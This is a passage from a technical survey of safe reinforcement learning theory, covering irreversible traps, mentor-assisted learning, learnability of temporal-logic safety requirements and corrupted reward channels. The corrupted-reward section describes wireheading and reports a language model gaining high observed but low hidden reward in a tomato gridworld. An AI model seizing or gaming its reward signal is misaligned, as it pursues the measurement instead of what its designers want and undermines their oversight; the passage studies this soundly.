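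A less obvious way is to change what regret measures, by comparing the agent at each step with the best policy from its present state instead of with a policy that started at the beginning. Every action in Hell gives a reward of 0, so an agent there matches the best available policy and has no further regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that, under this measure, an agent that went straight to Hell counts as a success.

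According to Kosoy, algorithms that achieve low regret under these assumptions across sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying everything. This is harmless in a reliable simulator, but unacceptable in spaceflight or surgery if the simulator leaves out important details.

Designers can also supply knowledge in advance, such as a list of forbidden actions. The belief that Moldovan and Abbeel give their agent is another example. The Heaven or Hell problem disappears if the knowledge supplied in advance identifies the right button, but then the agent no longer has to learn which button is dangerous.

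### Killed or incapacitated

Measuring from the present state is a lenient standard, since it forgives every past disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard can drive an agent to destruction. They call a policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν whose probabilities a computer can calculate,

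$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here h is the history so far, V^π is the policy's value from that point on (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and V* is the highest value any policy could get from there. The environments never reset and may depend on the whole history.

The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value does not approach 1, the value of receiving maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event E, with probability 1 E either happens or becomes inaccessible. The paper's title refers to the case where E is the destruction of the agent.

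An event E is inaccessible unless some recognisable kind of situation recurs infinitely often and a computable policy, followed for k steps from that situation, causes E with probability at least ε > 0. The policy, k and ε must be the same each time. An agent is "incapacitated" if it has not been destroyed and its destruction has become inaccessible.

To see how the proof works, suppose a robot keeps returning to a lever that has a 1% chance of destroying it at each pull. After surviving 50 pulls and gaining nothing, it decides never to pull again. A second world could be identical until the 51st pull, after which all rewards are maximal forever. This world is computable and consistent with everything the robot has seen. If the robot is in this world and never pulls again, it stays below the best possible value by a fixed amount, so its policy is not asymptotically optimal.

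The robot must therefore pull a 51st time, and the same argument then applies to the 52nd. Its chance of surviving n pulls is 0.99^n, which is below 1% after 500 pulls and tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to sequences of any finite length, and call the result the Try Everything lemma. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

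The word "incapacitated" is stronger than the theorem justifies. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, and they compare this to psychiatric hospitals that keep pens away from patients. But they accept that a chess program cannot destroy itself and isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense. An agent whose designer keeps it away from everything dangerous would also satisfy the theorem.

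The assumption to change is that the agent must do well in *every* computable environment, including those where one more pull of the lever leads to Heaven. A Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability, can decide against another try. In an example from the paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of one half that the date never comes. With γ = 0.9, one attempt at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the second action will never give a reward is 102/103, and another attempt has an expected value below 0.46. The agent therefore stops exploring and won't discover the change if the date does come.

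### Asking a mentor

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent only needs to ask one question of someone who knows what the buttons do. Deciding when to ask is difficult, because an agent that asks at every step has learned nothing, and one that asks too rarely may fail to ask when it matters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which catastrophe means any irreparable harm.

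In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input x_t, a list of n numbers that describes its situation. It then either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who demonstrates the action that the mentor's policy π^m prescribes. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, provided none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

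$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Multiplying the payoffs makes this criterion much stricter than ordinary regret. A 0.1% risk per round is a negligible average loss, but over 10,000 rounds it leaves about a 0.0045% chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the regret per round, to approach zero as T grows. They also require the number of queries to be sublinear in T, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

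To learn anything about inputs on which it hasn't queried the mentor, the agent needs some connection between inputs. The paper assumes local generalisation:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This assumes that when an agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption can fail, unless the numbers used to describe the two spots place them far apart.

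A general guarantee is impossible even with local generalisation and a mentor who is always safe. For any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries to the mentor, worst-case expected regret tends to 1, so in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

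The proof divides the interval into f equal sections and offers two actions. In each section, one action is safe throughout, and an independent coin toss can decide which. The other is safe at the edges but becomes riskier towards the middle, where the chance of survival falls to 1 − L/(2f). Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. A query in one section therefore provides no information about any other.

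The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of rounds, T. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries and about 31,600 sections, with L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 96% of the sections, because they never receive a query. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 63,000, but the agent makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of surviving all the rounds is about 2%. With a million sections, each risk would be so small that even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of at least about 61%. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one.

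### A mentor whose policy is learnable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any of the 2^f patterns of safe actions. The VC dimension of a class of policies is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. Here it equals f, which grows without limit as T increases. But if the mentor always takes one action below some unknown cut-off and the other above it, the VC dimension is 1, and each answer rules out many possible cut-offs.

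Plaut and colleagues prove that the impossibility no longer holds if the agent knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains the mentor's policy, and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that rules out even the cut-off policies. Either condition also makes learning possible in the standard model without catastrophes, so the risk of catastrophe does not shrink the set of policies these conditions make learnable.

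The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies and limits the number of mistakes by lowering the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally acts on a policy drawn according to the weights. But before taking an action, it finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor, which limits the harm from each mistake.

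Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, each with an added risk of about T^(−2/(2n+1)), so the total added risk is about T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, that is 100 mistakes with an added risk of 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total. The mentor still has to answer about 100,000 queries.

A learnable class is not enough without local generalisation. If any wrong action could be fatal, the agent must never make a mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it can't do this even with finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

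### Earning reward without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so the 2025 paper also requires it to earn reward. The paper considers MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible transitions and no resets. Its regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1. Local generalisation now applies to the transitions, so copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the distance between the two states.

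Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the reward the agent loses because it is in worse states than the mentor, and the reward it loses by choosing worse actions in the states it is in. The loss from worse states is the harder one to control, because a single wrong transition can reduce the reward on every later step. A total deviation of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) can therefore cost up to T times as much. This gives a regret bound of order

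$$T \cdot T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}} = T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

again without constants and logarithms, and the bound on queries has the same order. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the algorithm asks on the first step, since it has no earlier input to compare with, and follows the mentor to Heaven.

The bound is sublinear for every dimension n, but it weakens quickly as n grows. If all constants equal 1, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to 10% only after 10^(2n+2) steps.

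| Dimension of the state | Order of regret and queries | Steps until 10% need help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 1 trillion |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 10^22 |

At one step per second, 10^22 steps would take more than 300 trillion years, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. These are upper bounds, so another algorithm may need much less help. Plaut and colleagues also expect an initial set of data to improve these bounds significantly. More fundamentally, the algorithm has to measure the distance between states perfectly. In practice, it must reliably recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which nobody yet knows how to do.

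### Delegation and pessimism

Kosoy's earlier agent aims to do more than match its mentor. It faces one of N known finite MDPs, each paired with a hypothesis about how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability, but it may otherwise act quite badly.

The agent picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If not, it delegates the step to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. In the Heaven or Hell problem, each button fails this check under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice reveals which world the agent is in.

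For a discount factor γ, regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, or a lifetime of about 10,000 steps, regret is 1,000 and the number of delegations is 10, ignoring constants. But the constants grow roughly as N^(3/2), and the result covers only finitely many states and hypotheses, and requires one of the hypotheses to be correct.

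Cohen, Catt and Hutter drop those limits in an agent called Mentee, which defers to its mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching. They tested it in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, but not that it is safe, since it may still walk into a trap when it acts on its own.

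*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds a safety theorem. Its agent considers a countable set of world models, takes the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β, and maximises its worst-case reward across them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero.

Let E be something that has never happened, such as a flood in the building. One of the agent's models matches the true world except that all reward stops forever once E happens. Until then, this model predicts exactly as well as the truth, so no evidence can count against it. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the model in its set and avoids any action that would cause E. The Try Everything lemma uses a model altered in the opposite way, so that an untried action leads to Heaven.

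The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world and c_E is the prior probability of the copy divided by that of the true world. The designer never has to define E, although checking for it must be within the computing limits of the agent's models. If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, a 1% bound requires 1 − β to be 10^(−11). An agent that cautious will also avoid being the first to do many useful things. The agent is an ideal one, too, because computing its beliefs is intractable except for very simple sets of models.

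*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect with a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a large negative reward −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has far more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. If its expected value falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any ε > 0. Cohen and Hutter had proved that such a shortfall eventually vanishes, but not how quickly.

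Both papers measure the agent's shortfall starting from its present history, so an agent already in Hell could satisfy either performance theorem. Only the safety theorems rule out entering Hell, and only if the mentors avoid it themselves. The regret bounds of Kosoy and of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues directly count the loss from entering Hell, but they hold only for narrower classes of worlds.

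### When there is nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with an option to abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The agent can instead commit to an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 but with no lower bound. Committing is beneficial on a fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

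Suppose every input is at distance T from the familiar one. Committing always gives a reward of 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad world. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, an agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the good world, and an agent that commits once loses at least 999 in the bad world. Abstaining gives the agent no information about which world it is in, so its worst-case regret is at least about 500. The agent can stay safe by always abstaining, but then it can't guarantee sublinear regret.

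If the inputs come from a fixed distribution instead, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that achieves sublinear regret. It commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops committing in parts of that region where the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. As with the mentor, the bound weakens quickly in higher dimensions. It also holds only if abstaining is harmless, which may not be true for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

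## Safety requirements with no time limit

Resets would solve the Heaven or Hell problem, but learning cannot guarantee some safety requirements that have no time limit, even when the agent can restart any number of times and does no harm while it learns. A robot might train in a simulator for a year without entering the reactor room, and its designer would still not know whether it will stay out forever.

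### Formulas in place of rewards

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of states. It adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬): G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and U "until". "Never reach q" becomes G ¬q, and "eventually reach h" becomes F h. A policy's value is the probability that its infinite run satisfies the formula.

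Designers like such formulas because rewards are hard to get right by hand. Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, gives the example of a robot that should reach a flag without stepping in water, on tiles where it slips one time in ten. The designer must choose a bonus for the flag and a penalty for water. If the penalty is too small, the robot wades through the water to save time, and if it is too large, the robot never leaves its first tile. The robot does best when the penalty is between about 0.5 and 4, but this range depends on the discount factor and on how the environment behaves, which the designer doesn't know. The formula F flag ∧ G ¬water specifies the task without a bonus or penalty.

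A 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, calls reward design tedious and error-prone. A formula that states the requirement also gives the designer something to check the finished policy against, whatever method produced it. For some formulas, no discounted reward function is an adequate substitute.

### What a finite run can settle

A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. Few safety requirements are finitary as people naturally state them.

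| Requirement | Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid q now and at the next step | ¬q ∧ X ¬q | Yes | Yes |
| Never reach q | G ¬q | No | Yes |
| Eventually reach h | F h | Yes | No |
| Keep returning to the charger c | G F c | No | No |

Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an agent can learn a formula with a PAC guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary. The guarantee must hold in every finite MDP, and the probability of satisfying the formula must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples N may depend on the formula but, as before, not on the transition probabilities.

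The positive half of the theorem relies on existing algorithms. A finitary formula translates into a machine that follows the run and outputs success or failure within H steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success, and a standard algorithm for tasks of fixed length learns to maximize that reward. The machine can be enormous for a long formula, but the number of samples needed stays polynomial in the size of the MDP.

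### A door that rarely opens

The negative result needs only three states. A robot starts in a corridor g and has two actions, both of which usually leave it there. In world 1, the first action takes it to h with probability p, and the second takes it to q with probability p. In world 2, the actions swap roles. The robot can't leave h or q, and the requirement is F h, meaning that it must eventually reach h. In each world, a robot that always chooses the action that can lead to h satisfies the requirement with probability 1.

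1. Every policy leaves the corridor sooner or later, because both actions have a chance p of opening a door at each step. Whichever action takes the robot out leads to h in one world and to q in the other. A policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, and if ε is below 1/2, no policy is good enough in both.
2. If none of the learner's samples shows the robot leaving the corridor, the learner has the same evidence in both worlds. In at least one of them, its chance of producing a good enough policy is then at most 1/2.
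3. The probability that N samples show no departure is at least (1 − p)^N, so the learner fails in one of the worlds with a probability of at least half that. To keep this below δ, it needs

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

Suppose p is one in a million and the agent takes 10,000 samples. It has about a 1% chance of seeing a door open, and otherwise it has to guess. In one of the two worlds, its chance of learning the right action is therefore at most about 50.5%. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs at least 2.3 million samples, or 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. A designer who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples the agent needs, and no fixed number is enough for every p.

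The same two worlds also rule out a guarantee for G ¬q, because the robot avoids q forever only if it ends up in h (ignoring runs of probability zero). Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that every formula outside the finitary class has a run whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For example, a robot that sits at its charger forever satisfies G F c, but at any point it could still leave for good and violate the formula. For each such formula, they then label a slightly larger version of the corridor and its two exits so that satisfying the formula means reaching h.

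An agent that keeps sampling will eventually tell the two worlds apart, but nobody can say in advance how many samples it will need. Irreversibility plays no part in this, since the theorem covers even a learner that can jump to any state, try any action and observe the result as often as it likes, at no risk. Computation is not the obstacle either, because planning for a formula like this would be easy if the designer knew the transition probabilities.

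Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran 15 existing algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of turning formulas into rewards with one of three standard learning methods. In the three-state world, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They counted a learned policy as successful if its probability of satisfying the formula was within 0.1 of the best possible. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, and smaller values of p required more samples. Results were similar in a gridworld with traps, where the robot often failed to move.

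These experiments can't test a claim about all possible algorithms, but they show that existing ones slow down at ordinary values of p. For a 90% success rate, the lower bound is only 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001.

### Why a small error matters so much

At about the same time, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved a weaker theorem with a similar pair of worlds. A robot can stay in one room or move permanently to another. One room is safe forever and the other has a tiny chance of disaster at each step, but the robot doesn't know which is which.

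In this version, the agent proposes a policy after every step, and the guarantee allows at most N bad ones, so more than half of the first 2N + 1 policies must be good. If the hazard is small enough, the agent will very probably see no disaster in those steps in either world, so it will propose the same policies in both. More than half of them would have to be good in each world, so at least one would have to be good in both, but no such policy exists.

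This result proves that no algorithm can handle the whole class of safety requirements, because the class contains at least one requirement that no algorithm can handle. Yang, Littman and Carbin instead settle the question separately for each formula, so a designer can tell exactly which requirements an agent can learn.

Alur and colleagues do offer a useful explanation, which is that "never" is not a robust requirement. A criterion is robust if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model is also nearly best in reality. Discounted reward has this property. The earlier corridor with a hazard and a safe exit shows why "never" lacks it. If the robot meets the hazard with probability a and the exit with probability b at each step, its lifetime risk is a/(a + b). When b is 0.09 and a is one in a million, that risk is about 0.001%, so an agent that mistakes a for zero does little harm. If there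 is no exit, the lifetime risk is 0 when a is exactly 0, but 1 when a is positive, even if it is only one in a trillion. The agent would have to know that a is exactly zero, which it can't establish from any finite sample.

Long-run average reward has the same weakness. If every step in a safe state earns a reward of 1 and every step after a disaster earns 0, the best average reward depends on whether the hazard is exactly zero.

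### One more number about the environment

The theorem requires N to be independent of the transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) relaxes this condition by giving the agent one extra parameter. The algorithm covers all omega-regular requirements, a class that includes every LTL formula and also requirements such as "inspect the valve at every second step".

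Under a fixed policy, a robot in a finite world eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps it needs to visit every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the longest such time among policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. It measures how long the agent must watch to learn what will happen forever. In the three-state world with p equal to one in a million, T is about three million steps for ε = 0.05.

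Given T, the algorithm builds a model of the environment from its samples. It assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times leads to success, which gives it a reason to try that action. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, resets and updates the model. It stops when its policy can no longer run into unfamiliar actions within T steps. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the final policy is then within 6ε of the best. Ignoring logarithms, the number of steps on which the current policy is more than 9ε short of the best is at most of order

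$$\frac{|S|^{3}\,|A|\,T^{3}}{\varepsilon^{4}}.$$

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because T grows without limit as p shrinks.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small gridworld with a trap, where the robot had to keep visiting two cells. Including the memory needed to track this requirement, the problem had 12 states, and T was 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state, and the run took about 40 minutes. The theorem guaranteed a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best, but every policy they observed was optimal, so the required number of tries is probably far higher than necessary. For the three-state world with p at one in a million, the same formula requires about 8 × 10^16 tries of each action, although the lower bound is less than two million samples. The guarantee is therefore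 practical only where T is small.

A designer will rarely know T directly. Perez and colleagues show how to bound it from the smallest positive transition probability in the environment, but the bound is very loose. In their gridworld the smallest probability is 0.2, which gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, while the true value of T is 19.

Knowing the smallest probability also lets an agent conclude that a transition doesn't exist. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 3,000 tries without a door opening give 95% confidence that there is no door. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) attribute the impossibility result mainly to not knowing this number. Given a lower limit on it, their algorithm learns which transitions exist and then keeps its regret over K episodes to the order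 of √K. Regret is the sum, over all episodes, of how far each policy's probability of satisfying the specification falls short of the best possible.

The designer of a simulator or a dice game can look up its smallest nonzero probability. For a robot in a real building, assuming that such a minimum is known means assuming that no possible fault is rarer than, say, one in a million per step. It is hard to see what evidence would support that, and testing is most likely to miss the very rare faults.

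Without any such knowledge, the designer can still ask for convergence in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that an agent can eventually learn optimal policies for all these requirements, which settles a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. It gives no bound on how long the agent will take to reach a good policy. Another option is an algorithm that stops when its time runs out and reports how close to optimal it can prove its policy to be, though in the worst case it can prove nothing.

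More recent work refines these results but doesn't overturn the theorem. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the first near-optimal sample bounds for its class of requirements, assuming the learner can sample any state and action. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) presents a goal-reaching algorithm that improves its estimates of the missing parameters in stages and becomes optimal in the limit. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out a problem with the popular shortcut of translating the formula into rewards with an adjustable setting, such as the discount factor. The translation is faithful only when the setting is beyond a threshold that depends on the same unknown probabilities.

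### Promises with an end date

Designers can also change the requirement. "Reach the flag within 15 steps without touching water" is finitary, so an agent can learn it with a PAC guarantee. Discounted versions of the logic achieve something similar without a fixed deadline. In geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, every operator expires at a random time. If "never reach q" has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, it lasts about ten steps on average.

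*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* explains why this works. It proves that an agent can learn any objective whose value a computer can calculate to any accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run. With a 10% chance of expiry at each step, nothing that happens after step 44 can change the value by more than 1%. Ordinary "never reach q" fails this condition, because a run that has avoided q for a million steps still has value 0 if it ever reaches q and 1 otherwise. Yang uses the result to show that geometric LTL is learnable.

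An agent can meet this guarantee without learning which action is right. In the three-state world with p at one in a million, the wrong action has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to q before the ten-step requirement expires, so either action satisfies the PAC guarantee. A deadline of 1,000 steps isn't much better, because the wrong action then fails only 0.1% of the time. Yet an agent that keeps choosing it for three million steps has a 95% chance of ending up in q. The designer can make the choice matter by lowering the chance of expiry to one in a million per step, so that the wrong action fails about half the time, but the agent then again needs roughly a million samples to find the right one.

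Still, the designer now chooses the horizon, and a machine with a limited service life may have a sensible one. If a robot will take 100,000 steps before it is scrapped, a hazard of one in ten million per step adds only about one percentage point to its lifetime risk. About 30 million tries of an action without an accident give 95% confidence that its hazard is below that level, and the designer can calculate this number before the first test.

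## Learning when the observed reward may be false

Thirty million tries without an accident are good evidence of safety only if the robot's sensors would have recorded an accident. In the results so far, the agent's observations were reliable, even if it observed too little. When the reward signal can be wrong, an agent can fail even in a world with no traps and with unlimited time to learn.

### True and observed reward

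A cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use this example to introduce the corrupt reward MDP, which adds one function to an ordinary finite MDP. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures what the designer wants. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

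$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In the shower, C maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1. Where the sensor works, C leaves the reward unchanged. The agent always knows its state but sees only the observed reward, although its regret depends only on the true reward.

The model also covers programming errors, badly chosen scores such as the one in the boat race, and wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. In the tomato grid, the corrupt state is the cell with the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini, without training, averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4 there, whereas Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 on both.

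This kind of corruption is harder to learn from than noise. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) studies a learner that receives an arbitrary reward at a random fraction of time steps. If that fraction is small, most rewards observed in each state are still correct, so repeated visits help. But the shower gives the same false reward every time, so the robot learns nothing by returning to it.

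### A twin world with reversed rewards

Suppose the designer rules nothing out, so that any true reward function may occur with any corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent π then satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi', t),$$

where Reg is the worst-case regret over t steps. In words, no agent's worst case is less than half as bad as that of the worst possible agent.

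Suppose a robot can move freely between rooms A and B, and its sensor shows a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. In one world the sensor is right. In the other, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The sensor readings are the same in both worlds, so the robot spends the same expected share x of its time in A. Compared with always staying in the better room, it loses an average of 1 − x per step in the first world and x in the second, so it loses at least 1/2 per step in one of them. The worst agent, which always stays in the wrong room, loses 1 per step.

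The general proof builds such a twin for every world:

1. Take any world μ with true reward Ṙ and corruption function C. Its twin has true reward 1 − Ṙ and a corruption function that first subtracts the true reward from 1 and then applies C.
2. The two subtractions cancel, so the observed reward is the same in both worlds. They form an exact indistinguishable pair, and the agent behaves the same way in both.
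3. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. An agent that earns G over t steps in μ therefore earns t − G in the twin.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in μ. The highest possible total in the twin is t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in μ and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin, and these add up to M − m.
5. The agent therefore has a regret of at least (M − m)/2 in one of the two. If μ is the world where M − m is largest, M − m is also the greatest regret that any agent can suffer.

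Wolpert's theorem needs an average over all possible worlds, but here two are enough.

The factor of one half understates the problem in larger worlds. A robot that moves freely among ten rooms spends at most a tenth of its time in at least one of them. The readings give no information about the true rewards, so that room could be worth 1 and the others 0. Every agent therefore loses about 0.9 per step in some world, and a robot that ignores its sensor and picks rooms at random does no worse.

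Everitt and colleagues call the theorem "not surprising", because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection with the true one. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false one. They conclude that a designer has to state how the two rewards are related, and they then ask how much a reasonable assumption about this helps.

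### Two false readings out of ten

The next result assumes conditions that strongly favor the agent. At most q states are corrupt, and the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state. High true rewards are also common among the risky states, which are those where the designer cannot guarantee that the sensor is accurate. For any δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

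Everitt and colleagues consider two agents. One maximises the observed reward. The other is Bayesian. It treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. One might expect the Bayesian agent to do well, since it has nothing to gain from a false reading. But for n risky states, with at least two possibly corrupt, there is a class of worlds with all these advantages in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

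$$1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

For ten risky states, that is 0.9.

Suppose the Bayesian agent has explored ten rooms and the sensor has shown rewards of 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1.0. It concludes that the room showing 1.0 has the highest expected true reward, and stays there. In another world of the same class, that room is worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 is worth 1.0, while the other eight readings are correct. Only two states are corrupt, and high rewards are as common as before, because the true rewards are the same ten numbers in a different order. The agent sees the same readings in this world, so it settles in the same room and gets 0.9 less per step than it could, forever.

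Distrusting very high readings doesn't help the agent. If it prefers the room showing 0.8, there is a world where that room is worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 is worth 1.0. If it prefers the room showing 0.1, there is a world where all the readings are correct.

The theorem assumes that the Bayesian agent's initial beliefs satisfy one condition: in at least one world, after the agent has seen every reading, one state has a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. The proof needs this because it works by corrupting the state the agent prefers. Almost all initial beliefs meet the condition (the exceptions have measure zero), but a very uniform belief may not. The theorem needs no such condition for the reward maximiser, because the proof can use a world where only one state shows 1.0.

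This theorem covers two particular agents, while the first covers every agent. In the ten-room class, a robot that ignores its sensor and picks a room at random does much better in the worst case. Because high rewards are common, the lowest true reward is at least 0.1, the second lowest at least 0.2, and so on. The average is therefore at least 0.55, so the random robot's regret is at most 0.45. Both failing agents commit to one state, and a single false reading there is enough to give them high regret.

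### Readings from other rooms

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is there, so a robot that gets a false reading in the shower has no reading from elsewhere to check it against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state receives a reading about another state picked at random. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the reward for showering.

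Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state is now one where the readings the agent receives while in it may be wrong, whichever state they are about.

| Feedback | Readings received in state 1 | Readings received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1: 0 | State 2: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
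| Decoupled | State 1: 0, state 2: 1 | State 1: 0, state 2: 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because both readings would have to be false. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

The two sets of readings happened to agree. If they had differed, the agent could not have determined which was false. The general theorem therefore requires that the agent can get a reading of each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. At most q states are corrupt, so most of those readings are right. With one corrupt state, readings from three states are enough. If the agent can also reach every state, it can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time.

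The bound on that time is very large because the proof uses an agent that explores by walking at random. For a five-by-five grid with four actions, it is about 2 × 10^15 steps. An agent that knows the map and can wait in each cell until it has received information there about all 25 cells would need about 2,400 steps on average.

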